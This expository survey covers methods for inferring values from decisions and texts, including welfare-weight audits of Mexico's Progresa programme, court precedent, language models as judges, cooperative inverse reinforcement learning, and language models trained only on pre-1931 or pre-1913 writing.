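Bail researchers start with an aim and look for decisions that fail to serve it. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) instead starts with an official ranking of who should get help and infers the values behind it.

Suppose a grant would improve household A's life by 10 units and household B's by 5. An office that puts A first may simply be choosing the household that gains more. If an office that knows these figures puts B first, it must value each unit of B's gain more than twice as much as a unit of A's. Economists call this relative value a welfare weight.

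The same ranking can therefore reflect opposite values. If an office gives priority to the poor when everyone would gain equally, it must be favouring the poor. If the poor would gain more, it may be weighting everyone's gains equally. If the poor would gain much more but get only slight priority, it must be favouring the rich.

Björkegren and colleagues write the value of helping a household as

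welfare weight × (gain in consumption + λ₁ × change in school days missed + λ₂ × change in children's sick days + C)

where λ₁ and λ₂ convert schooling and health into units of consumption, and C is the value of giving the help even if it changes nothing. The welfare weight depends on the household's income, its size, and the age, education and indigenous status of its head. The analysts first estimate the gains. They then look for the weights that make the official ranking most probable, treating it as a series of softmax choices. The office picks one household from the whole list, another from those that remain, and so on.

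The gains have to be estimated from an experiment, because an ordinary archive has the selective labels problem. Progresa, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, provided that experiment. It paid poor households an average of about $20 a month, on condition that they went to regular medical check-ups or sent their children to school. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues compared the two groups to estimate how much different kinds of household gained, using data on 6,642 households with both a young child and a child of school age.

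Progresa's ranking gave indigenous households 47% more priority than otherwise similar households, but indigenous households also gained much more from the money. Once the analysis accounts for this larger gain, the ranking implies a welfare weight for indigenous households that is 11.7% lower than for others (95% confidence interval about 4% to 19% lower). If the programme had weighted all households equally, it would have given indigenous households far more priority than it did. The table shows this ranking and others that would have followed from different values. The last three rows keep the household weights inferred from Progresa but count only one kind of gain.

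| Values behind the ranking | Priority of indigenous households | Sick days per young child, per month | School days missed per child, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progresa's actual ranking | 47% higher | 0.637 | 0.168 |
| Equal weight for every household | 316% higher | 0.655 | 0.164 |
| Only schooling matters | 38% lower | 0.647 | 0.140 |
| Only health matters | 69% higher | 0.567 | 0.171 |
| Only consumption matters | 477% higher | 0.635 | 0.165 |

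The ranking also implied more weight for poorer and larger households. The estimates for schooling and health were too imprecise to be very useful. Taken literally, the health estimate implies a slight preference for children to be ill, but the data are also consistent with no preference. In 2021, Björkegren and colleagues asked 315 Mexican residents whom such a programme should favour. The residents' welfare weights were broadly similar to those inferred from the ranking, but they valued children's health and schooling much more.

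Probably no one at Progresa wanted to give indigenous households less weight. Its designers built the ranking to identify households with low incomes, before the experiment had shown who gained most. If they assumed that all households would gain equally, they were favouring indigenous households. The same ranking therefore implies a weight for these households that is either well above average or below it, depending on what the designers believed about the gains. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can make the inferred values differ from the real ones. They present their method as an audit that shows officials what their policy implies, so that they can change it if they disagree.

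The method also assumes that nobody valued any outcome left out of the formula. If an official were racially biased and the analyst left race out, the bias might show up as a preference for a certain level of income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore advise including any characteristic that might be a source of bias, as well as those officials say they want to favour.

### What a court judgment adds

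Courts leave a fuller record, because judges usually explain their decisions. In common law countries such as England and the United States, a court must follow precedents from earlier cases. Only part of an earlier judgment is binding, called the *ratio decidendi*, or the reason for the decision. Later courts may ignore the rest, called *obiter dicta*, or things said in passing.

Lawyers have argued for over a century about which part of a decision, called the ratio, binds later courts. *What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two views. Lord Halsbury, a British judge, held that the judge's arguments are binding, while the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart held in 1930 that the facts of the case and its outcome are. Suppose a court has awarded damages for pain caused by a knife. On Goodhart's view, a later court should also award damages for pain caused by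 a similar instrument. The argument behind the award, which Halsbury would treat as binding, may be abstract enough to cover psychological pain as well.

Goodhart pointed out that many judgments contain little or no reasoning, yet courts still treat them as precedents. Judges' behavior is also evidence for his view, because those who dislike a precedent often say that its facts were different, which is easier than overruling its logic. In the terms used for the clinic, Goodhart would have later courts learn from the content of decisions, while Halsbury, whose view is still the conventional one, would have them learn from the rationale.

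Valvoda and colleagues tested whether a precedent's facts or its arguments are more useful for predicting what a court will do next. They used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings. The court has no formal rule of precedent, but in practice it follows its earlier decisions. The researchers trained language models on 7,627 cases to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court would find a state had violated, and tested them on another 982. One model received only the facts of the new case. A second also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents the judges cited, and a third received the precedents' arguments in place of their facts.

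The researchers measured each model's error with the same logarithmic loss that engineers use to train a clone, averaged over the test cases.

| What the model saw | Average loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the new case | 2.99 | – |
| With precedents' facts and outcomes (Goodhart) | 2.81 | 0.18, or 6% |
| With precedents' arguments and outcomes (Halsbury) | 2.68 | 0.31, or 10% |

A reduction of 0.18 means that the model typically gave the right answer a probability about 20% higher than it did without the precedents, and 0.31 means about 36% higher. The arguments were therefore more informative than the facts, but even with them the model removed only a tenth of the uncertainty.

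The result varied between articles. For the ban on torture, arguments reduced the uncertainty by 17% and facts by 10%. For the right to life, facts reduced it by 22% and arguments by 15%. Facts also did better for freedom of assembly. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on comparing facts when a concept is hard to turn into a clear test, as the right to life is when a case concerns abortion or euthanasia. But there were too few cases for each article to be sure. The models also processed only the first few hundred words of the precedents, and may have missed arguments that a lawyer would follow.

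*ECtHR-PCR* (2024) supports Halsbury's view with a different test on the same court, in which a program had to find the precedents relevant to a new case. The program did better when it searched the legal arguments than when it searched the facts or even the whole judgment. One likely reason is that judges restate the important facts when they argue, so the arguments may have helped partly by showing which facts the judges thought mattered. A bare record of facts and outcomes lacks this information. In the clinic example, the software team would similarly learn a lot if the nurse had underlined the severity scores.

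### Language models as judges

Language models are trained on many judgments, including the judges' reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether a model would decide a case as judges do by repeating an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

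The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant and not by precedent. The reverse was true of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and of law students who had earlier taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to make the model behave more like the judges by rewording its instructions. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules without regard to anything else.

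Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner does not take this as proof that the models are better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A judge who departs from the rules may have made a mistake or may be following a sense of justice, and the experiments cannot show which.

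He attributes the difference to AI learning the "official story" of law from published opinions, without access to the motives and pressures behind them. This is plausible, but GPT-4o also learned from many other kinds of text, and no experiment has isolated the effect of the opinions.

Models trained on much the same legal texts can also give conflicting advice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Legal scholars have long disagreed about this question, so the written record contains arguments for both answers. A model's answer must therefore depend on something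 else, such as its later training.

Other legal standards depend on what ordinary people think, which court judgments record only indirectly. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes a study of whether chatbots agree with people about how a "reasonable person" would think or act. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the article also reports "worrisome trends".

### Whether written reasons are the real ones

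In the early 20th century, American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that rules alone do not explain how judges decide. In their view, a judge may reach a result through sympathy, experience or politics and then look for legal reasons to support it. If so, the reasons in a judgment are rationalisations, and a system trained on them will learn how judges write rather than the values that produced their decisions.

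The war crimes experiment provides some of the best evidence for the realists. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original version with the federal judges, also collected the judges' written reasons. The judges wrote about precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics, although those characteristics had affected their decisions. Anyone who read only the written reasons would have concluded that the judges behaved much as GPT-4o later did.

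The reasons language models give are open to the same doubt. Posner notes that the models produce plausible legal arguments but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that legitimate legal interpretation requires more than putting words on a page, and that supporters of using language models for it have yet to explain what else is needed.

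One reply to the realists is that a judge's stated reasons have effects regardless of what led the judge to the result. Where precedent applies, later courts must follow the ratio. If a judge rules for a sympathetic defendant on the ground that the police needed a warrant, the ruling also helps later defendants in the same position, sympathetic or not. The results of Valvoda and colleagues fit this reply, since the arguments in earlier judgments would be unlikely to help predict later ones if they had no effect. The evidence is not conclusive, because those arguments also restate the facts.

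Having to give reasons may also change the decision. In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, Aharoni, Nahmias and colleagues (2023) asked 214 university students to choose between prison and probation for offenders in written scenarios. Students who had to justify their choice chose prison less often. The reduction was largest, at about 25%, when they had to justify the sentence in light of the prison capacity it would use. The participants were not judges and no one was actually sentenced, but the result suggests that people don't always decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

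These replies work better for courts than for individual judges. By publishing its reasons, a court commits itself to treating later cases in a certain way, and a system could learn those commitments even if the judge who wrote them had other motives. But the judgment alone isn't enough to establish what those motives were. Similarly, the selectors at St George's probably would not have written "foreign surname" as a reason for rejecting an applicant.

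## Methods that recover more than the choices

The nurse has not retired yet, so the software team can do more than read the ledger. It can ask the nurse for a lesson, ask the nurse questions, look around the clinic or compare the nurse with others. Each of these adds information that the 200 choices do not contain, although most methods for using it have been tried only in simulations.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

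IRL assumes that the demonstrator simply does the task efficiently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this rules out teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot never shows it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, which depends on a number (or list of numbers) θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Both players get more reward when the robot knows more about θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

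In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its best estimate is the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the human, but 50 staples and 50 paperclips would have been worth 50. If the human instead makes one staple and one paperclip, they are worth 1, which is 0.02 less than two staples. The robot then infers that the human likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, which raises the combined value of what the human and robot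 make from 46.92 to 51.

For any θ, making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed strategy is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert would have reason to do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert's ordinary performance is not always the best lesson, even for a robot that expects such a performance.

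They also ran a test on a simulated grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. When a simulated teacher also visited a second area of high reward, the robot's estimate of the whole grid improved. Over the 500 reward functions, robots that watched the teacher did better on every measure than those that watched the expert. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the human would make some mistakes. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing, and one that assumes perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that make the same path best.

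The nurse's ledger records an expert's ordinary work. In an afternoon, the nurse could instead make up a page of entries in which the younger patient is the sicker one, and the team would learn more from that page than from another year of the ledger.

However, the simulated teacher knew θ exactly and knew how the robot would learn from it, while the nurse may know neither. The best strategies also require the two players to agree beforehand on how to read each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. Those strategies were also hard to calculate. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculation exponentially easier and no longer had to assume a rational human. In the larger problems they could then solve, the simulated human still taught, and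 the robot recognized the human's actions as teaching.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People may not notice what their demonstrations fail to teach. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for these gaps itself. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot sorts the features of the task into those the demonstrations covered well, those they left underspecified, and those that are irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to find the underspecified features and a language model to help rule out the irrelevant ones.

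The robot then forms a starting belief about the weight of each feature. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about the person, and sets the weight of the apple close to zero. It shows the user two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair that should reduce its uncertainty the most. It also tells the user which feature to focus on.

Suppose the software team considers "favour the sicker" and "favour the older" equally likely, and the nurse's answers follow the true rule 88% of the time. If one of two patients is both sicker and older, the nurse's choice between them leaves both probabilities at 50%. If the team asks about the 30-year-old with appendicitis and the nurse picks that patient, the probability of "favour the sicker" rises to 88%. A second such answer raises it to 98%.

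In simulations that began with ten demonstrations, the robot with the corrected starting belief scored 13.0% higher than a standard questioning method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Both the corrected belief and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation but did not significantly prefer that version overall.

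The people in this study were not expressing their own values, because the researchers had told them what to aim for. The researchers also told the robot which feature was underspecified. In the simulations, the robot had to work this out itself, and it sometimes discarded a correct lesson and needed further questions to relearn it. Narrow questions also caused a problem, because someone who attends only to the distance from the person cannot show how much that distance matters compared with the distance from the laptop. When one feature was underspecified, the simulated robot's score peaked after a few explained questions and then fell.

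The robot can only ask about features on its list. If the nurse decides based on how frightened patients look, no question about age and severity will reveal that.

### What people leave behind

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the surroundings are evidence of what they want. A robot new to a house, for example, has no record of what its owner did, but it can see the results.

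In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not knock over a vase. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. Suppose there are two equally short routes across the room and the vase stands on one of them. If Alice did not care about the vase, she would take each route half the time, and the chance of it surviving ten crossings would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she cared enough to avoid it 99% of the time, the chance would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The intact vase is over 900 times as likely if she cares, so a robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely would now be 99.9% sure that she does. It would learn almost nothing about whether she likes walking on carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

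The full method does this for every possible past. For a reward function with weights θ, the probability of the present state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

where the sum runs over all sequences of states and actions that end in s₀, and the softmax rule gives the probability of each action. The method looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable, allowing for prior expectations about them, and adds the resulting reward to the one Alice specified.

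Shah and colleagues compared this approach with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One robot followed only the specified reward. Another received a penalty for any change to the features of its surroundings, and a third received a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
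| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, but the reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
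| Vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for change broke the toy train to keep it in the same place. The new method failed in the last test because Alice's shortest route did not go past the vase, so the unbroken vase was not evidence that she cared about it. When the robot was not told where Alice had started, it allowed that she might have passed the vase, and left it alone.

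Reward ambiguity appears here too. In the battery tests, the robot saw a running train and one battery fewer than before. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fitted what it saw almost equally well. This did no harm in the test, but in a house without a train, a robot with the same belief might throw the batteries away.

The robot also has to know how the world works and roughly how long Alice has been acting in it. Two apples in a basket suggest an interest in apples if she has just arrived, but not if she has had all day. Shah and colleagues gave the robot this knowledge and a hand-made list of features. They add that the method would miss some things people want, such as oxygen in the air, because no one arranged them.

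At the clinic, the team might notice that one treatment room near the entrance is always empty. A room in a busy clinic is unlikely to stay empty by chance, so someone probably keeps it free for emergencies, a concern that the ledger does not record. But the method assumes that one person produced the state of the world, and most institutions are shaped by many people. A previous nurse or a safety inspector may have decided to keep the room free.

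### Assumptions about how people think and what they share

The team can also draw on what is known about people in general. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. For example, people rely on habits to save the effort of planning when time is short. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to decisions that people thought about longer.

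An assumption about how people make mistakes can reverse the preference an analyst infers from their choices. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which children point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they will get the one they did not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five, and so get the two. An analyst who assumed that the children chose what they wanted would conclude that they prefer fewer treats, but one who assumed that small children struggle to suppress an impulse would conclude that they prefer more.

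The same approach might help with the nurse's Friday refusals. If tiredness causes them, they should mostly involve requests that take effort to judge, and obvious emergencies should still get a slot. A rule about holding slots back would apply to easy and difficult requests alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which simplicity could not separate values from mistakes. If it does, that is because it makes the normative assumption that people are trying to act sensibly within their limits. But an analyst who can choose those limits freely could still present almost any habit as a sensible way to save effort.

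Another useful assumption is that people in similar positions have similar values. Hierarchical Bayesian models treat each person's values as a draw from a distribution for the group, and estimate the person's values and the group's distribution together. Suppose the team obtains ledgers from nurses at nine other clinics, and these ledgers do include young, very sick patients. All nine nurses favoured the sicker patient. If the team began by treating every share of nurses who favour the sicker patient, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, the probability that the tenth nurse does too is now 10/11, or about 91%. The evidence for this comes from the other nine nurses, because the tenth nurse's own ledger still fits both rules.

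Moral learning could work this way. A learner might first find out from many people how much weight they usually give to the interests of relatives, friends and strangers, and then need only a few choices to estimate a new person's weights. But the model pulls its estimates of unusual people towards the average. If the tenth nurse favours the old, the team will be 91% confident in the wrong answer until it sees a distinguishing case. The nine nurses might also share a mistake, which the model would treat as a shared value.

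### Giving the values names

A learned reward function may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody can read as values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore start from a list of named values when they learn their separate scores and weights. For the clinic, the total might be

w₁ × urgency + w₂ × respect for age

If two nurses disagreed, the team could then ask whether they had different ideas of urgency or merely gave it different weights.

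Choices alone cannot settle that question, because all the totals stay the same if the team doubles every urgency score and halves w₁. The learner needs evidence about each value separately, such as a judgement about which of two decisions better serves urgency, or a fixed scale for the scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine IRL with learning from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. They tested this on the route-choice task and in a firefighting simulation, where the meaning of the values was especially hard to learn.

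Someone also has to supply the list of concerns. If one is missing, its influence may show up as weight on something else, as Björkegren and colleagues warned about aid programmes.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to write the list. In constitutional AI, engineers give a model written principles, called a constitution, and it uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis and colleagues work in the other direction, from judgements that people have already made to principles that would reproduce them:

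1. A language model reads each pair of answers, sees which one the person chose, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle, picked at random, from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program counts how often the result agrees with the person's choice.
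5. The program discards principles that do not help or that rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons from AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to write the constitution and another 65 to test it. OpenAI's GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices without a constitution, so they also reversed all the choices to see whether the method could learn values the model did not share. Agreement with the reversed choices rose from 27% without a constitution to 66% with one, a large gain but less than the roughly 73% that simply reversing GPT-4o's usual judgements would have scored. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a written principle may have little effect on a model with a strong tendency to judge the other way.

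The method can also reveal tendencies people might not admit to. In two of three datasets, a principle favouring numbered lists matched over 70% of the choices to which it applied. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 52 to 58%. Findeis and colleagues warn that the people who made the choices may not have used any of these principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

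Given the clinic's ledger, the method might propose both "choose the sicker patient" and "choose the older patient", and both would match all 200 entries. The method could not choose between them, but the nurse could read them and cross one out. If a behavioural clone relied on age, the nurse would have no written rule to correct.

### Learning from two cultural groups

The same ideas can also apply to the shared values of a group. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 US residents, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The chef in the other half of the kitchen, secretly a computer program, had to walk further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could pass an onion across, but this took time they could have spent on their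 own soups.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a lot. It may not be entirely cultural, because 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants. Oliveira and colleagues say gender's influence deserves further study. Sharing also increased significantly in the third round among participants who had received help in the second, but not among those who had received none.

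The researchers then used maximum-entropy IRL to learn one reward function for each group from the first round. Each function's inputs were 18 numbers describing the state of the game, such as the player's position and whether the other chef had an onion. If an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

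The researchers then ran two tests in new settings. In all six new kitchen layouts, the Latino group's reward function gave sharing more weight relative to cooking than the White group's did. The second test used a different task, in which an agent with a regular income decided at each step whether to give money to a poorer one. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", kept the learned values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

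The reward function did make it possible to carry something over to the donation task, which a clone of the players' movements could not even have attempted. But the researchers, not the agent, decided that onions corresponded to money. They also had no data on how the two groups of people would behave in the donation task. It was a new case in the terms of the divergence test, but nobody knows whether the agents' donations matched the groups' values. Oliveira and colleagues note, as a reason for doubt, that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People may likewise share onions in a game where nothing is at stake, yet keep their money.

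### Can a reward function represent values?

Most of these methods produce a reward function or a set of weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that neither preferences nor the numbers researchers use to summarise them represent values well.

Promises are one difficulty for a standard reward function, which scores only the present state and action. Whether a phone call on Friday keeps a promise depends on what the nurse said on Monday. Engineers can add "promised to call on Friday" to the description of the state, but they have to anticipate every part of the past that might matter.

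A second difficulty is that some choices involve goods that people cannot put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would make the person prefer it, but it may not. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

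Their deeper complaint is that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. People form preferences for reasons, using concepts such as honesty and health, and without knowing those reasons it is hard to predict what they would endorse in a new situation. Sotala had earlier given an example from American law, which once held that landowners controlled the space above their land to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right because it cost landowners little and made air travel possible. A system that had learned only that people preferred unlimited ownership would have had no basis for predicting that the change would seem right.

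Values can be the inputs to a reward function, as they are for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but think it is not enough. Judging whether an action is helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, which is more complicated than reading off a feature. That is a good objection to simple features, but a reward function can use the result of a complicated judgement as an input. Goods that cannot be compared are harder to handle, because a reward function still has to combine them into a single number.

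Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. The clinic would still have to give the slot to someone, but a system that recognised such a case could refer it to a person instead of relying on a meaningless difference between two scores.

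More flexible models of preference address part of the objection. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents one that can represent circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives each option a single score can't represent these. The new model outperformed standard reward models on several benchmarks, but it still learns which option people choose and not why.

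Reward functions also have a practical defence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept. A reward function is compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and offer little guidance in new situations. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing a driving route is probably such a task, since most drivers will accept a toll to save enough time.

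Changing preferences are harder to accommodate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current fine-tuning methods for treating preferences as uniform and fixed, and cooperative IRL likewise assumes that θ never changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A nurse who has never had to choose between a sick 30-year-old and a frail 75-year-old may form a view only when the software asks, and the wording of the question may influence that view. The system could then match the nurse's stated preferences perfectly because it had helped create them.

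Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people the systems affect. At the clinic, patients and staff might agree on rules for urgent appointments, using the nurse's ledger as one piece of evidence about what has worked, but the goal would not be to pass on the nurse's values.

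## Models trained on the writings of past eras

The clinic's ledger records what the nurse did but not what the nurse thought about it. Old books and newspapers, by contrast, contain praise, condemnation and argument about conduct, but seldom a full account of it. In the past two years, several groups have trained language models only on texts published before a chosen date. If a model learns a period's outlook from these texts, it should judge new cases roughly as people of the time would have.

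### How talkie was built

Talkie was the largest of these models when it came out in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and that they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931. The texts are books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

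This produced a base model, which simply continues any text a user types in. Fine-tuning it on modern conversations would have made it a chatbot, but would also have brought in modern knowledge and manners. Levine and colleagues instead tuned it in three stages:

1. They made questions and answers out of old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and collections of fables, and fine-tuned the model on them.
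2. They had talkie answer new prompts and used a present-day model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge the answers. Training then made the kind of answer Claude preferred more likely. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and another present-day model, Claude Opus 4.6.

They warn that users may find talkie's answers offensive because it "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on", but they report no test of whether it reflects those values. They tested its language, numeracy, general knowledge and programming, and measured the probability it assigns to later events.

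Talkie's moral answers are harder to interpret because Claude's ratings were used to train it. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this stage. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but it may still have given harsh answers lower scores. If the chatbot condemns child labour, it could have learned to do so from reformers of the 1900s or from Claude. A defence of child labour would more likely come from the old texts, since Claude is unlikely to have encouraged it. Asking the base model would be a cleaner test, because Claude never rated it.

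The chatbot's period is also vaguer than its cut-off date suggests. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking talkie 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. One reply gave Buchanan as the American president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen adds that the etiquette manuals shifted the chatbot's manner back towards the late Victorian period. A mixture of the two periods is a poor guide to either, because slavery was legal in much of the United States under Buchanan and had been illegal for 65 years by 1930.

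Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, showed talkie's moral verdicts to people living now. They randomly assigned 240 participants to talkie or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and asked them to guess whether the model would call various situations good, bad or neither. People tend to think earlier generations were more moral than their own, and this tendency weakened more in the talkie group, presumably because some of talkie's verdicts struck participants as worse than modern ones. But participants knew which kind of model they had, and Yakura and colleagues say such an experiment cannot establish what people in the past believed.

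### Evidence from other period models

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep modern influence out of the tuning. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. When they tuned it to answer questions, they accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the" and "this", came from a particular old passage. They still used present-day models to write some of the questions and to help choose which examples to keep.

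Some later text still got into the training data. Library catalogues may date a journal by its first issue, so recent volumes of long-running series passed the filter. An early version of the model correctly explained that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation in the United States, which Luo and colleagues traced to a congressional journal that began in 1789. A leaked fact like this one can be recognized by its date, but they point out that later social values may also have leaked and would be harder to detect. If the model gave an unusually tolerant answer for 1913, nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it came from a reformer of the time or from a misdated volume of the 1960s.

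In Luo and colleagues' leakage test, the tuned versions gave correct details about at most 0.6% of events after 1913, but only about 20% of earlier events, so the low figure partly reflects how little the model can recall. Their other tests concern language and reasoning rather than values. For example, the model defines "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. They say that the model reflects "one possible 1913 worldview", which is about as much as these results support.

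*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) looked more directly for a period attitude. Kocur trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. The two larger models both continued the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" in the style of a newspaper column. One produced a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other wrote what looked like demographic analysis, with invented figures that contradicted each other.

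These are single samples, and the prompt asked for the topic. A language model picks its words partly at random, so another attempt could have produced different text. A modern model can also write antisemitic text if a prompt leads it to. To estimate how often prejudice appears without such prompting, Kocur took 2,577 continuations of openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. A word-list search flagged 320 of them, about 12%, as mentioning one. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged 3 to be prejudiced. At that rate, about 30 of the 2,577 would be prejudiced, or just over 1%, but with so few readings the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than double. Five modern AI models also judged a similar set using Kocur's written definition of prejudice, and the highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest.

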